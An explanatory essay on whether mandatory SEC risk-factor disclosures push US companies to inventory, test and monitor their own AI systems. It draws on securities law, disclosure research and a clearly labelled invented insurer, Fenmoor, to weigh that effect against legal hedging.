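# Do mandatory AI risk disclosures make companies understand their own AI systems?

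## What companies must disclose, and what understanding an AI system requires

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must publish an annual report that describes the risks of investing in them. Most large US companies now name artificial intelligence (AI) among those risks. They warn that their own AI systems may make mistakes, that competitors may use AI better, that criminals may use it against them, or that new laws may restrict it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees US securities markets, enforces the disclosure requirement. Congress and the SEC designed it to help investors judge what a share is worth, not to improve how companies run their software.

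Some people expect mandatory disclosure to make companies understand their AI systems. They argue that a company must investigate a risk to describe it truthfully, so the duty to disclose pushes managers to find out which AI systems they run and how those systems fail. Skeptics reply that lawyers can write an adequate warning without finding out any of this. Others are satisfied with the current rules, since a company must already report anything about its AI that would matter to investors.

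### The annual report and its risk factors

Listed companies file an annual report, Form 10-K, with the SEC. Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for the narrative parts of filings, sets out what those parts must contain. Item 105 of the rulebook governs the risk factors section, which describes the material risks of investing in the company and appears in the 10-K as Item 1A.

The SEC first published guidance on risk factors in 1964 and has required a risk factor section in annual reports since December 2005. For fifteen years companies had to describe the "most significant" factors that made an investment risky. In its 2020 release amending Item 105, the SEC complained that companies often listed much the same risks as others in their industry, although the rule already discouraged generic ones. It cited a 2019 study by Anne Beatty and colleagues, who found that risk factor sections grew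 by more than 50 percent in word count between 2006 and 2014, while the rest of the 10-K grew by about ten percent.

The 2020 amendment replaced "most significant" with "material", a term with a settled legal meaning. Under the current rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 17.229.105 (Item 105) Risk factors*, a company must explain how each risk affects it and put any generic risks at the end, under the caption "General Risk Factors". If the section exceeds 15 pages, the company must also add a summary of at most two pages near the front. SEC staff estimated that about 40 percent of filers exceeded that length. The SEC, quoted in the National Law Review, predicted that the changes would lead to risk factors more closely tailored to each company.

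Item 105 does not specify how a company should identify its risks. It does not require testing, record keeping or expert review, and a company complies by producing text. Smaller reporting companies, a category the SEC defines by size, do not have to include risk factors in the 10-K, so readers cannot conclude anything just from the absence of AI in a small company's report.

Boilerplate is wording so general that it could appear unchanged in another company's report. Specificity is how far a disclosure uses names, places, numbers, dates and concrete mechanisms. Companies that offer shares to the public for the first time must also publish risk factors, and these can be quite specific. According to the Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic warned in a recent filing that its models could develop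 too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, a risk that an insurer or a supermarket chain could not copy into its own report.

In the United Kingdom, the Companies Act 2006 requires companies to describe their principal risks and uncertainties in the strategic report section of their annual reports. Non-binding guidance from the Financial Reporting Council calls for them to disclose risks specific to their own business (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026, *The AI Risk Observatory*).

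### Materiality, disclosure controls and the safe harbor

A fact is material if it is substantially likely to matter to a reasonable investor's decision. The SEC (2023) traces this test to three Supreme Court cases, *TSC Industries v. Northway*, *Basic v. Levinson* and *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano*. In *Basic*, the Court weighed both the probability and the size of events that may or may not happen, which include most risks. *Matrixx* concerned reports that a cold remedy had made some users lose their sense of smell, and the Court held that such reports could be material even if they were too few to be statistically significant.

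Both rulings bear on AI. A manager who has to weigh a risk's probability against its size needs to estimate both, which isn't possible without having examined the system. Materiality also depends on importance to investors, which can differ from importance to the people a system affects. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects a few hundred applicants harms them but may be immaterial to a company with billions in revenue.

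Listed companies must also maintain disclosure controls, the internal procedures that bring reportable facts to the people who sign the filings. At a large company these usually include questionnaires to the business units and a committee of lawyers, accountants and managers that meets before each filing. The chief executive and the chief financial officer must evaluate the procedures and personally certify the report. This rule comes closer than the other general disclosure rules to requiring companies to find things out, but it covers only information that they have to report. If nobody in a claims department thinks an AI error is reportable, the people who sign the filings may never learn of it, even if the procedures appear sound.

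The safe harbor, which Congress enacted in 1995, protects companies from liability for forward-looking statements that come with meaningful warnings. Suppose a company predicts that AI will cut its costs and names the important factors that could prove it wrong. If the savings do not appear, shareholders who sue over the prediction will generally lose. Risk factors supply many of these warnings, so lawyers have a strong interest in their wording. The safe harbor does not cover statements of present fact, such as "An employee reviews every rejected claim."

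The SEC's Division of Corporation Finance reviews filings and sends comment letters asking companies to explain or revise passages. Companies answer in writing, and the SEC later publishes the correspondence. In *SEC Comment Letter Trend*, Mogilevich, Ho and colleagues counted at least 92 comments about AI in a sample issued since 2021. Breheny, Fox and colleagues report in *Matters To Consider for the 2026 Annual Meeting and Reporting Season* that the total number of comment letters and the number of companies receiving them both fell in the year to June 2025. Staff can press a company to justify a claim about its AI, but they do so in writing and do not test the model.

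### No item for AI

*Market Trends 2025/26* (2026), a survey of current filings by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that the SEC has adopted no AI-specific disclosure rules for companies that issue securities. The general law on materiality, fraud and misleading statements applies instead. SEC staff said in June 2024 that existing requirements could cover AI, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). They said they would look for disclosure of a company's own risks and its current and planned uses of AI, and for a reasonable basis for any claim about AI's prospects. They added that the statement created no new obligations.

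Like AI now, cybersecurity once had no SEC disclosure rules of its own. In 2011, SEC staff said that several existing requirements could still apply to it, including those on risk factors and disclosure controls. The Commission expanded that guidance in 2018. In 2023, it concluded that companies were still disclosing too little and adopted dedicated rules. These added a cybersecurity section, Item 1C, to the 10-K and require companies to report an incident on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material.

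In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee proposed a modest step in that direction for AI. It judged current AI disclosures "uneven and inconsistent" and recommended that the Commission require each company to adopt a definition of AI and disclose how, if at all, its board oversees the technology. Mondaq's *SEC Advisory Committee Joins Public Companies in Seeking AI Related Disclosure Guidance* lists these proposals alongside companies' complaint that they cannot tell what the Commission expects. The committee also wanted companies to report separately, where material, on AI's effects on internal operations and on consumers. Its recommendations do not bind the Commission.

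SEC chair Paul Atkins is more interested in shortening companies' risk factors than in adding to them. In January, Atkins (2026) opened a review of all of Regulation S-K in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, aiming to elicit material information and stop compelling the rest. In February, he argued that companies could focus on their more distinctive risks if they did not have to list every contingency, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026). Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) describes one of his ideas, a shared repository of risks common to all industries that either companies or the SEC would maintain.

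The SEC's regulatory agenda set October 2026 as the target for a proposal to "rationalize" disclosure practices, according to Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* (2026). A proposal is an early stage of rulemaking, and companies still work from the 2020 wording of Item 105. The SEC's November 13 proposal concerned executive pay, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026).

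The SEC continues to enforce the general rules. David Woodcock, its enforcement director, told Prentice (2026), in *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*, that his main concern was accurate disclosure of material information. A search of the SEC's own recent documents needs to include "super intelligence" as well as AI, because an executive order of September 29, 2026 directs federal agencies to use that term instead (Hunter, 2026, *Six Takeaways From the SEC’s 2027 Exam Priorities*).

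### Four checks on understanding

An engineer might say that a company understands an AI system when it can explain why the system produced a particular output. Even the developers of the largest models can do that only in part, and almost every company would fail. A more useful standard for this subject concerns the organization, and an auditor with access to its records could apply it. In this sense a company understands its own AI systems when it meets four conditions:

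- It has an AI inventory, meaning a maintained list of the AI systems it builds, buys or uses, with an owner and a purpose for each. The auditor would search purchase records and employees' computers for AI tools and see whether each one is on the list.
- It has assessed how each system can fail. The evidence would be a dated document, with test results where possible, on the errors to expect, how much they could cost and who would bear the cost.
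- It has assigned someone to monitor each system. The auditor would ask for the person's name, the figures that he or she watches, and the last time those figures led to a change.
- It learns of incidents. Here the auditor would start from a failure that certainly happened, such as one in a customer's complaint, and trace how far up the company the news traveled and how long it took.

The other three conditions depend on the inventory, because nobody can assess or monitor a system without knowing that the company has it. Donahue (2026) advises companies to inventory and map their uses of AI across products, operations, finance and other functions as part of getting their disclosures right. This advice is evidence of what careful lawyers recommend, but not of how many clients follow it.

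The length of the inventory also depends on what counts as AI. Insurers have set prices with statistical models for decades, and a company could include those models or leave them out, depending on its definition. The advisory committee proposed that each company adopt a definition, which would at least let readers see what the company counted as AI.

Individual employees hold a company's knowledge, and an engineer may know about a flaw for months before anyone who works on the 10-K hears of it. The four conditions concern whether someone responsible for the system has the facts. Whether those facts reach the annual report depends on the company's disclosure controls. A company could meet all four conditions and still publish a poor risk factor because its engineers and lawyers never talk.

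### An invented insurer

Fenmoor Insurance and all the figures about it here are invented. It is listed in New York, sells home and car policies, collects $4 billion a year in premiums and earns about $300 million. Its AI comes from four places.

| System | Where it comes from | One way it can fail | Who would notice first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims model | Fenmoor's own engineers | It underestimates repair costs after an unusual storm | Claims adjusters, when customers dispute the payment |
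| Hiring screen | A software vendor | It ranks older applicants lower | Perhaps nobody, since rejected applicants see only a refusal |
| Customer chatbot | Another firm's language model, with Fenmoor's policy documents added | It assures a customer of flood coverage that the policy lacks | Call center staff, after the flood |
| Unapproved AI tools | Employees' own accounts | Customers' medical details leave the company | The employee who pasted them in |

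Jaworski and Sutton, who grade passages from UK annual reports, use a three-level scale that suits Fenmoor's choices. They class a passage as boilerplate if it could appear in any report, as moderate if it identifies an area of risk without a mechanism or a remedy, and as substantive if it describes a specific mechanism together with concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. Fenmoor's lawyers might begin at the bottom:

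> We use artificial intelligence in parts of our business. AI is a new technology, and errors in its output or changes in its regulation could harm our results and our reputation.

To write this truthfully, they need to know only that somebody at Fenmoor uses AI. They don't need an inventory, and the statement would be true even of a company that failed all four checks. It could still mislead if AI errors had already done material damage to Fenmoor's results, because a warning that they "could" would conceal that damage.

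A moderate version might read:

> We use AI to estimate claims, screen job applicants and answer customers' questions, and outside suppliers provide some of these systems. Inaccurate or biased output could cause us to underpay claims or reject qualified applicants, and could expose us to lawsuits and fines.

Writing this disclosure takes only a partial inventory, which one lawyer could compile in an afternoon by phoning the heads of claims, personnel and customer service. Anyone who follows the news could name the failures in its second sentence, so Fenmoor would not have to test anything. The inventory leaves out the unapproved tools because the department heads do not know about them.

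The substantive version is much harder to produce:

> A model we built makes the first payment offer on about 70 percent of our claims. In 2026 we found that it had underestimated hail damage to roofs, and we paid a further $38 million on reopened claims. Our claims audit team now compares a weekly sample of the model's estimates with those of human adjusters. Our customer chatbot runs on a language model that another company supplies and can change without our consent. In 2026 we recorded 212 conversations in which the chatbot misstated a customer's coverage. We prohibit employees from entering customer data into AI tools we have not approved, but we cannot detect every breach.

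Fenmoor needs a record to support nearly every clause here. To report the 70 percent figure, it must know where the model sits in its claims process and how much work passes through it. For the hail figure, someone must have compared the model's estimates with actual repair bills. The audit team must exist and do its weekly comparison, because this is a statement of present fact and the safe harbor would not protect it. The figure of 212 requires an incident log and someone who reads the chatbot's conversations, and the sentence about the supplier requires someone to have read the contract. Even the admission about unapproved tools requires Fenmoor to have looked for them.

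Fenmoor's 10-K does not mention the hiring screen. The company may have tested the screen thoroughly and concluded that, for a company that hires 600 people a year, no plausible lawsuit would matter to investors. Or it may never have examined the screen. The 10-K would read the same in both cases.

### What a reader can infer from the wording

Vague disclosure is therefore weak evidence that a company doesn't understand its AI systems. Fenmoor's lawyers might choose the boilerplate version because they have no better information, or they might choose it after reading the full incident log. Companies have reasons for caution. Several commenters on the proposal that led to the 2020 amendment told the SEC that many registrants write long risk factors because they believe length limits their legal exposure, and opponents of the 2023 cybersecurity rule warned that detailed reports would help attackers.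 Detailed disclosure could also show competitors how Fenmoor's claims model works. And if the company has examined its systems and found that none poses a material risk, Item 105 calls for a brief general sentence or nothing at all.

Detailed text is better evidence, but a good law firm can interview three managers, study the filings of Fenmoor's competitors and write a vivid account of a system that nobody monitors. Companies have a motive to pay for such work. Eric Juergens, a partner at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, told reporters for Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins’ SEC* that tailoring disclosure to the company and its systems reduces the risk of SEC comment letters. Generative AI also makes fluent detail easier to produce, and Jaworski and Sutton cite a concern, raised by Chiu in 2025, that companies may use it to write the narrative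 parts of their reports. Numbers and dates are harder to supply in these ways than descriptions, because a false number or date exposes the company to a fraud claim.

A hypothetical example shows how much lawyers can affect what risk disclosures reveal about a company's understanding of its AI. Of 200 companies, 100 pass the four checks and 100 fail. Thirty of those that pass write specific risk factors, while the other 70 stay vague out of caution. Only 10 of those that fail write specific ones. A specific report then has a 75 percent chance (30 out of 40) of coming from a company that understands its AI. For a vague report the chance is 44 percent (70 out of 160), slightly below the 50 percent for all 200 companies. If skilled lawyers instead produced specific text for 30 of the failing companies, both chances would be 50 percent, and the wording would no longer help a reader tell which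 companies understand their AI.

Nobody can work out from annual reports alone what proportion of companies would pass. That takes evidence from inside companies, such as interviews, internal documents that come out in litigation, audit findings, and incident reports that regulators can compare with a company's own log. At Fenmoor, an investigator could take one June conversation in which the chatbot promised nonexistent flood coverage and find out when, if ever, the people who draft the 10-K heard about it.

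## The case that disclosure duties make firms examine their AI

The people at a large company who know about its AI systems rarely have to combine what they know. At Fenmoor, the engineers know the claims model and the personnel department knows the vendor of the hiring screen, but nobody needs to know about both. Supporters of disclosure duties argue that legally requiring a company to describe all of its AI would make someone responsible for collecting this knowledge by a deadline every year.

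The Investor Advisory Committee's draft recommendation offers some support for the view that disclosure duties make firms examine their AI. It listed several causes of uneven disclosure, including that companies had "not yet captured what they are investing into AI", according to Radical Compliance's *Call for More Corporate Disclosure on AI*. Panelists who had spoken to the committee wanted the SEC to define AI so that companies would "know whether they are using AI in the first place", according to SEC commissioner Hester Peirce (2025), in *Iceboxes And Soapboxes*. These are outsiders' opinions, since the committee did not examine any company's records.

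The committee also cited figures on S&P 500 companies, which Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeats. About 60 percent regard AI as a material risk, 40 percent provide AI-related disclosures and 15 percent disclose information about board oversight of AI. The first two figures conflict unless the source counted risk factors separately from other disclosures. Many companies therefore warn investors about AI without describing how their boards oversee it.

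### How a new item would work at Fenmoor

Suppose the SEC adds an item to Form 10-K that requires companies to describe how they deploy AI. Fenmoor's boilerplate risk factor, "We use artificial intelligence in parts of our business," would no longer suffice because it leaves out how the company uses AI. If Fenmoor files that sentence anyway, SEC staff can object in a comment letter. But if the item is worded to cover only material uses, the lawyers can decide on their own that only the claims model qualifies, without anyone outside the legal department hearing about it.

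If the item covers all uses, the lawyers have to ask other departments, so in September they send a questionnaire to 14 department heads. They could use the questions Gary Gensler, a former SEC chair, suggested for companies in an SEC video: where they use AI, and whether they developed it or bought it. Some law firms recommend such a survey even without a new rule. Shibolet's *SEC IAC Approves AI Disclosure Recommendations; Implications for Issuers and Boards* advises companies to map their AI company-wide and to document why they consider it material or immaterial. The survey can fail if people understand "AI" differently. Fenmoor's head of personnel, for example, may think of the hiring screen as recruiting software and answer "none".

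If the head of personnel answers correctly, Fenmoor has a list that includes the claims model, the hiring screen and the chatbot. The unapproved tools are still missing, because the employees who use them have little reason to report them. To find those tools, the technology staff would have to search network records, which they will do only if a lawyer thinks to ask.

The lawyers' spreadsheet also has columns for each system's owner, latest test and known errors. The completed version lists neither an owner nor a test for the hiring screen, and the claims department has written "hail" under known errors. A lawyer asks about this entry and learns that the finance department booked the $38 million in reopened claims as storm losses, without connecting it to the model. Fenmoor has now learned something that no single department knew. It could easily have missed this, because the item requires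 only a description of how Fenmoor deploys AI. The lawyers added the extra columns on their own initiative, even though an empty test column could become evidence in a rejected applicant's lawsuit.

Next, the chief executive and the chief financial officer must certify the report. Because they sign personally, they may ask the heads of claims, personnel and customer service to confirm their entries in writing. A manager who guessed in September may then check before signing. The executives also have reason to make sure the report doesn't contradict the company's other records. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, warn of lawsuits and regulatory trouble when the records that new state AI laws require differ from what a company tells investors. But if the company leaves the hiring screen out of the 10-K as immaterial, the two executives can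 sign without learning whether anyone ever tested it.

Finally, the draft goes to the board's audit committee. A director notices that it lists an owner for the claims model but none for the hiring screen, and asks why. Management does not want to give the same answer next year, so it appoints an owner and orders a test for age bias. Fenmoor has changed its conduct before any investor has read the report. But the director can only notice the gap if it is still visible in the draft, and the lawyers may have obscured it. The board might also respond by creating an AI committee that meets twice a year and never examines a system.

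The process can easily fail partway. If each of the six steps worked at 80% of companies, independently of the others, only about a quarter of companies would complete all six (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). Supporters can fairly reply that completing only some of the steps is still useful. A company that gets no further than the department heads' answers has a partial inventory it lacked before, and can use it as the starting point for the next year's questionnaire.

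### Real effects and the unread report

Accounting researchers call such changes in conduct real effects. *The Economics of Disclosure and Financial Reporting Regulation* (Leuz and Wysocki, 2016), a review of the empirical research on disclosure rules, says a real effect occurs when those who must disclose change their behavior in the real economy because of the mandate, for example by investing differently. *Real effects of disclosure regulation* (Sellhorn, 2017) points out that some disclosure rules are meant mainly to change conduct, such as those on reporting the ratio of chief executives' pay to that of their workers and oil companies' payments to governments. The SEC's May 2026 proposal on semiannual reporting, excerpted by Mondo Visione, also acknowledged that less frequent disclosure "may affect management incentives".

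Most of the explanations that Leuz and Wysocki discuss depend on outsiders using the information a firm discloses. Better reports let investors and analysts monitor managers, who then waste less money. They can also make capital cheaper, so that more projects are worth undertaking. Customers can influence firms too. In 1997, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in their windows. A 2003 study by Jin and Leslie found that inspection scores rose, diners began to respond to differences in hygiene, and fewer people went to the hospital with foodborne illnesses. However, diners see the grade as they enter the restaurant, while hardly any of Fenmoor's customers will read its 10-K.

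Preparing a disclosure can change a company's conduct even if nobody reads it. Managers may learn something while collecting the facts, as Fenmoor's did about the hail claims. They may also act differently in case an analyst, a competitor or a plaintiff's lawyer reads what they write. That caution should fade if they come to believe that nobody reads the section, but the learning should continue as long as they keep collecting the facts. This argument goes somewhat beyond Leuz and Wysocki, who focus on effects that depend on outsiders.

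Two of the studies in their review come close to testing this argument. Cheng and colleagues (2013) examined companies that had to disclose weaknesses in their internal controls. These companies had been investing inefficiently, and the inefficiency disappeared in the years after the disclosure. This fits the argument, because a company has to find a weakness before it can report it. However, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers to assess their financial controls as well as report on them, so the improvement may have come from the assessment, which Item 105 does not require for AI.

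Christensen and colleagues (2016) studied a requirement that mining companies include their safety records in their financial reports. Safety citations and injuries fell, as did the mines' productivity, even though the records were already public. The companies did not have to discover anything new, so the most likely explanation is that safety got more attention, either from investors or from executives who now had to sign a report that included the safety record. AI is a harder case because the mines already had the records they were required to disclose. Fenmoor has no record of how its hiring screen treats older applicants, so its executives would need to have that data collected before they could pay attention to it.

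Disclosure can also push conduct in the wrong direction. Lu (2012) found that firms shift effort toward the aspects of quality they must report and away from the rest. Dranove and colleagues (2003) found evidence that public report cards on health care may lead doctors and hospitals to turn away high-risk patients. Similarly, Fenmoor might move staff off its hiring screen to watch its chatbot closely, because it must report on the chatbot. Leuz and Wysocki call the evidence on real effects relatively sparse and say studies that establish causes are rare. The research makes it plausible that disclosure duties lead firms to examine themselves, but none of these studies concerns AI.

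### The Investor Advisory Committee's recommendation

On December 4, 2025, the Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress created to advise the SEC, adopted its recommendation on AI by 14 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions (SEC, *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025*). SEC Chairman Atkins had rebuffed the draft that day, saying existing rules already cover material AI information (Bloomberg Government, *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies*, 2025).

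In the wording that Ervine (2025), in *SEC Investor Advisory Committee*, reprints from the draft, the SEC would require companies to:

- define what they mean by "Artificial Intelligence";
- disclose the mechanisms, "if any", by which the board oversees the deployment of AI;
- report separately on how they are deploying AI and, "if material", its effects on internal operations and on consumer-facing matters.

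Under the committee's proposal, as Crowell & Moring describes it, a company could write its own definition of AI or borrow one, such as that in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. It would disclose whether the board or a board committee is responsible for AI. It would also disclose AI's internal effects, including layoffs, retraining and changes to financial reporting, and its effects on consumers. An airline, for example, might explain how AI influences its prices. These disclosures would go under existing items of Regulation S-K, such as those on the company's business, legal proceedings, cybersecurity and management's discussion of results. The committee suggested a transition period of up to a year, which Shibolet says would let companies build internal processes. Supporters of the self-examination argument can point to that period, since companies that already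 had the facts would need less time.

The position of "if material" greatly affects how much a company must examine. In the draft it applies only to the effects of AI, so every company would have to report how it deploys AI. Crowell & Moring's summary applies it to the deployment as well. Fenmoor would have to survey its departments under the draft wording, but could stop at the claims model under the summary's. Peirce noticed that the definition and the board item had no materiality limit, and argued that the SEC may not require companies to disclose immaterial information unless Congress tells it to.

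None of the three items explicitly requires a company to disclose the risks of its AI. The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025) criticizes the committee for this and for leaving out AI that other companies deploy. It cites a lawsuit in which Reddit's shareholders allege that the company played down the damage Google's AI was doing to its business.

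### An incident report and an annual AI section

In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O’Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose going further. They work on the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council, a US nonprofit. Their model is the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule, which they believe led companies to devote more resources to cybersecurity.

One dataset contains 7,856 Form 8-K filings about AI from 1,741 companies, dating from November 2022 to September 2025. Most announced deals or financial results, and few mentioned safety. Of the filings with enough text to classify by tone, GPT-5 nano, a small language model, labeled 4,952 positive, 1,367 negative and 1,121 neutral. The filings show what companies chose to announce, but not whether they had looked for failures.

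Strauss and colleagues propose adding an item to Form 8-K for material AI incidents. They define an AI incident as a development arising from the use of AI that has a meaningful effect on the business, such as a model that misprices loans, an outage that interrupts service, or the sudden loss of a supplier's model that a product depends on. Companies would have to report a change to a model only if it had such an effect.

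They also want SEC guidance on how companies should notice incidents. Disclosure controls would flag statistically significant departures from historical baselines in figures that AI could affect, including insurers' loss ratios, credit denial rates and rates of harmful output. They would also flag changes such as weaker guardrails or the transfer of a core function to another company's model. Lawyers would then decide whether to file. Suppose customers normally reopen 4 percent of Fenmoor's claims each month, give or take half a point, but reopen 6 percent in July, after the hailstorms. Under this guidance, somebody would have to look into the increase that summer, well before the annual questionnaire. But SEC guidance is not binding, so Fenmoor could choose not to set up these controls.

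Strauss and colleagues propose adding a standing section on AI to Form 10-K. Each company would describe where it uses AI, which managers and directors are accountable, how it tests and monitors its systems, and what it does when something goes wrong. It would also describe its dependence on outside model suppliers, data sources and cloud companies. Machine-readable tags would make the answers easier to compare. Strauss and colleagues expect the annual section to encourage companies to take a longer view of these risks. They also propose continued enforcement against AI washing and changes to the rules that let large AI developers stay private.

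### What each item would require a company to know

The table sets the requested items against the four conditions for understanding: an inventory, an assessment of failures, assigned monitoring and knowledge of incidents.

| Requested item | What a company needs in order to answer | What it could still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI (committee) | None of the four | All four |
| Board oversight (committee) | None of the four | All four |
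| How it deploys AI (committee) | A partial inventory | Failure assessments, monitoring, knowledge of incidents |
| Material effects of AI (committee) | Monitoring of its most important systems, knowledge of very costly incidents | A full inventory, failure assessments |
| AI incident on Form 8-K (Strauss and colleagues) | Knowledge of incidents, and enough monitoring to detect them | A full inventory, failure assessments |
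| Annual AI section (Strauss and colleagues) | Part of all four | Any of them for systems it leaves out |

Fenmoor's lawyers could copy a definition of AI from a statute in five minutes, but the definition they chose would affect every later answer. In *Remarks by Commissioner Uyeda for Investor Advisory Committee Meeting*, Commissioner Uyeda (2025) expected boards and lawyers to struggle to separate AI from ordinary automation. If Fenmoor defined AI as software that generates text, its report would omit its claims model and probably its hiring screen.

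The board item has a similar weakness. Fenmoor could truthfully write that its audit committee oversees AI even if the subject is on the agenda only once a year. The securities law blog Free Writings doubts that any company would admit to having no oversight and expects generic answers. Peirce worried that the item would lead companies to create a "superfluous AI oversight function". Her objection implies that a disclosure item can change conduct, as supporters claim. A superfluous committee would not improve anyone's understanding, but a good one would probably start by demanding an inventory.

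The committee's item on material effects could require companies to measure those effects. To report what the claims model did to its costs, Fenmoor would have to compare the model's estimates with those of human adjusters. Uyeda thought companies might struggle to separate the effects of AI from the rest of their business. A company that finds this too hard may call the effects immaterial, but it will still need an estimate if it follows Shibolet's advice to document the basis for that judgment.

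The incident item would not distinguish a company with no AI failures from one with no way of learning about them, since neither would file anything. A deadline like the one in the cybersecurity rule would not help, because it would not begin to run for an error that nobody has noticed.

The annual section that Strauss and colleagues propose comes closest to meeting all four conditions. It would require statements of present fact about testing and monitoring. The safe harbor would not protect those statements, so Fenmoor would have good reason to check them. But Fenmoor could accurately describe its tests of the claims model and still leave out the hiring screen as immaterial.

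Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a voluntary draft from a nonprofit coalition of companies and civil society groups, contains similar questions. It recommends that companies explain how they identify and escalate AI problems and the thresholds for informing the board, and it suggests incident reports as a measure of safety. It also calls risk management and disclosure "distinct activities". The coalition published a separate draft framework for assessing AI risks in May 2026, and says that companies can use the results in their public reports. A company that follows this advice examines its AI before writing about it, whereas the case for disclosure duties depends on the requirement to write prompting the examination.

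## The case that disclosure duties produce legal hedging

Skeptics of disclosure duties expect companies' lawyers to publish very little of what the companies learn about their AI, and therefore to ask few questions about it. Their argument starts from the 1995 safe harbor statute, which protects forecasts accompanied by meaningful warnings. A broad warning can protect a forecast against almost any bad outcome, while a specific statement gives shareholders something to disprove.

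Researchers have tested parts of this argument on all kinds of risk factors, mostly from years before companies wrote about AI. They relied almost entirely on companies' published text, judges' opinions and SEC letters, which give only indirect evidence of what the companies knew.

### How a warning protects a forecast

Suppose Fenmoor tells investors that its claims model will save $60 million next year. The savings don't arrive, the share price falls and shareholders sue. Fenmoor's lawyers ask the judge to dismiss the case at once, arguing that the statement was a forecast and that Fenmoor had warned in its risk factors what could go wrong.

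Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2021), in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, studied how judges rule on such requests. The 2018 working paper of the same title explains that if the judge finds the warnings adequate, the case typically ends without any inquiry into what the executives believed. Otherwise, the company has only a weaker defense that depends on the executives' state of mind, and it may face discovery, the expensive stage when the other side can demand internal emails and test results. An early dismissal would therefore keep Fenmoor's records private, and nobody outside the company would find out whether it had tested the model.

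The congressional report on the 1995 act says that "boilerplate warnings will not suffice". Nelson and Pritchard (2014), in *Carrot or Stick?*, list cases in which judges enforced this. One appeals court withheld protection because a company's warnings had stayed the same while its risks changed, and another judge found a warning too cryptic for the average investor. But the statute does not require a company to name every risk, or even the one that later makes its forecast wrong.

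Cazier and colleagues read more than 500 judicial opinions from 1996 to 2015. When judges approved a company's warnings, their most common reason was that the text had warned investors of risks that could change the results. The most common reason for rejecting warnings was that the company had left out a material risk. Some judges also gave credit for length. One, ruling for Motorola, noted that its risk factors extended "beyond eight pages".

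If omission is the main danger, broad wording is the obvious protection. "Errors in our AI could harm our results" covers mistakes by the claims model, the chatbot and the hiring screen. "Our claims model could underestimate hail damage" would be of little use to Fenmoor if the savings vanished because the chatbot had promised flood coverage to thousands of customers.

### Fenmoor's choice in dollars

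Fenmoor and the figures in this example are invented. The company is choosing between the boilerplate risk factor and the substantive one, and its lawyers want to know which will cost less in court.

The lawyers estimate a 5 percent chance of a lawsuit over the $60 million forecast. If the judge accepts the warning, Fenmoor pays $1 million in legal fees and the case ends. If the judge rejects it, discovery and a settlement cost $20 million. The lawyers expect a judge to reject the boilerplate draft 25 percent of the time and the substantive draft 35 percent of the time. The substantive draft is riskier because it names particular failures, and the savings may fail to appear for a reason it doesn't name.

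The substantive draft also contains statements of present fact, which fall outside the safe harbor. If the claims audit team quietly stopped its weekly comparison in March, one of those statements is false. The lawyers estimate a 1 percent chance that a false statement like this leads to a separate $20 million lawsuit.

| | Boilerplate draft | Substantive draft |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit over the forecast | 0.05 × (0.75 × $1m + 0.25 × $20m) = $287,500 | 0.05 × (0.65 × $1m + 0.35 × $20m) = $382,500 |
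| Lawsuit over a false statement of fact | $0 | 0.01 × $20m = $200,000 |
| Expected legal cost | $287,500 | $582,500 |

The boilerplate draft costs $295,000 a year less than the substantive one. Fenmoor could narrow the gap by adding the boilerplate sentence to the substantive draft, so that the text covers everything and also gives details. That would remove the substantive draft's disadvantage in the forecast lawsuit and lower its cost to $487,500. This may be one reason risk factor sections tend to get longer.

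Knowing more about the AI narrows the cost gap further. If someone checks every factual sentence before filing, the chance of a false one might fall from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and the combined draft would cost $307,500. Specific wording is cheapest for companies that have done this work, which is a reason to treat it as some evidence of understanding. But even a well-informed Fenmoor would save $20,000 by using boilerplate.

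The amounts are small for a company that earns $300 million a year, and the calculation leaves out any benefit from investors who value the detail. Whether such benefits matter depends partly on who writes the section, since a legal department has to answer for lawsuits but rarely gets credit for a higher share price.

### What changed when risk factors became compulsory

From 1995, companies could choose whether to put risk factors in their annual reports, and the main benefit was protection in court. The SEC made the section compulsory from December 2005, and Nelson and Pritchard used the change to separate the effect of lawsuits from the effect of the rule.

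They estimated each company's chance of facing a securities fraud class action, using measures such as its size, share returns and trading volume. Only the top tenth of companies faced a substantial risk. They then drew random samples of 181 high-risk and 112 low-risk companies and followed their annual reports from 1996 to 2010.

The high-risk companies were writing about their risks long before the SEC required it. Their median risk discussion grew from 265 words in 1996 to 6,602 in 2010. The median for low-risk companies never passed 600 words while disclosure was voluntary. It jumped when disclosure became mandatory, but their discussions were still typically less than half as long as those of the high-risk companies.

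Low-risk companies did better on two other measures, repetition and readability. Nelson and Pritchard measured repetition by comparing the three-word sequences in a company's text from one year to the next. "AI is a new technology" contains three of them: "AI is a", "is a new" and "a new technology". If next year's report has "AI is a new tool", the two versions share two of four distinct sequences and score 0.5. Unchanged text scores 1. Before the rule, low-risk companies repeated more of their text than other companies did. Afterwards, the difference was no longer statistically significant once Nelson and Pritchard excluded 2005, when many low-risk companies were writing much of the text for the first time. The readability gap also closed.

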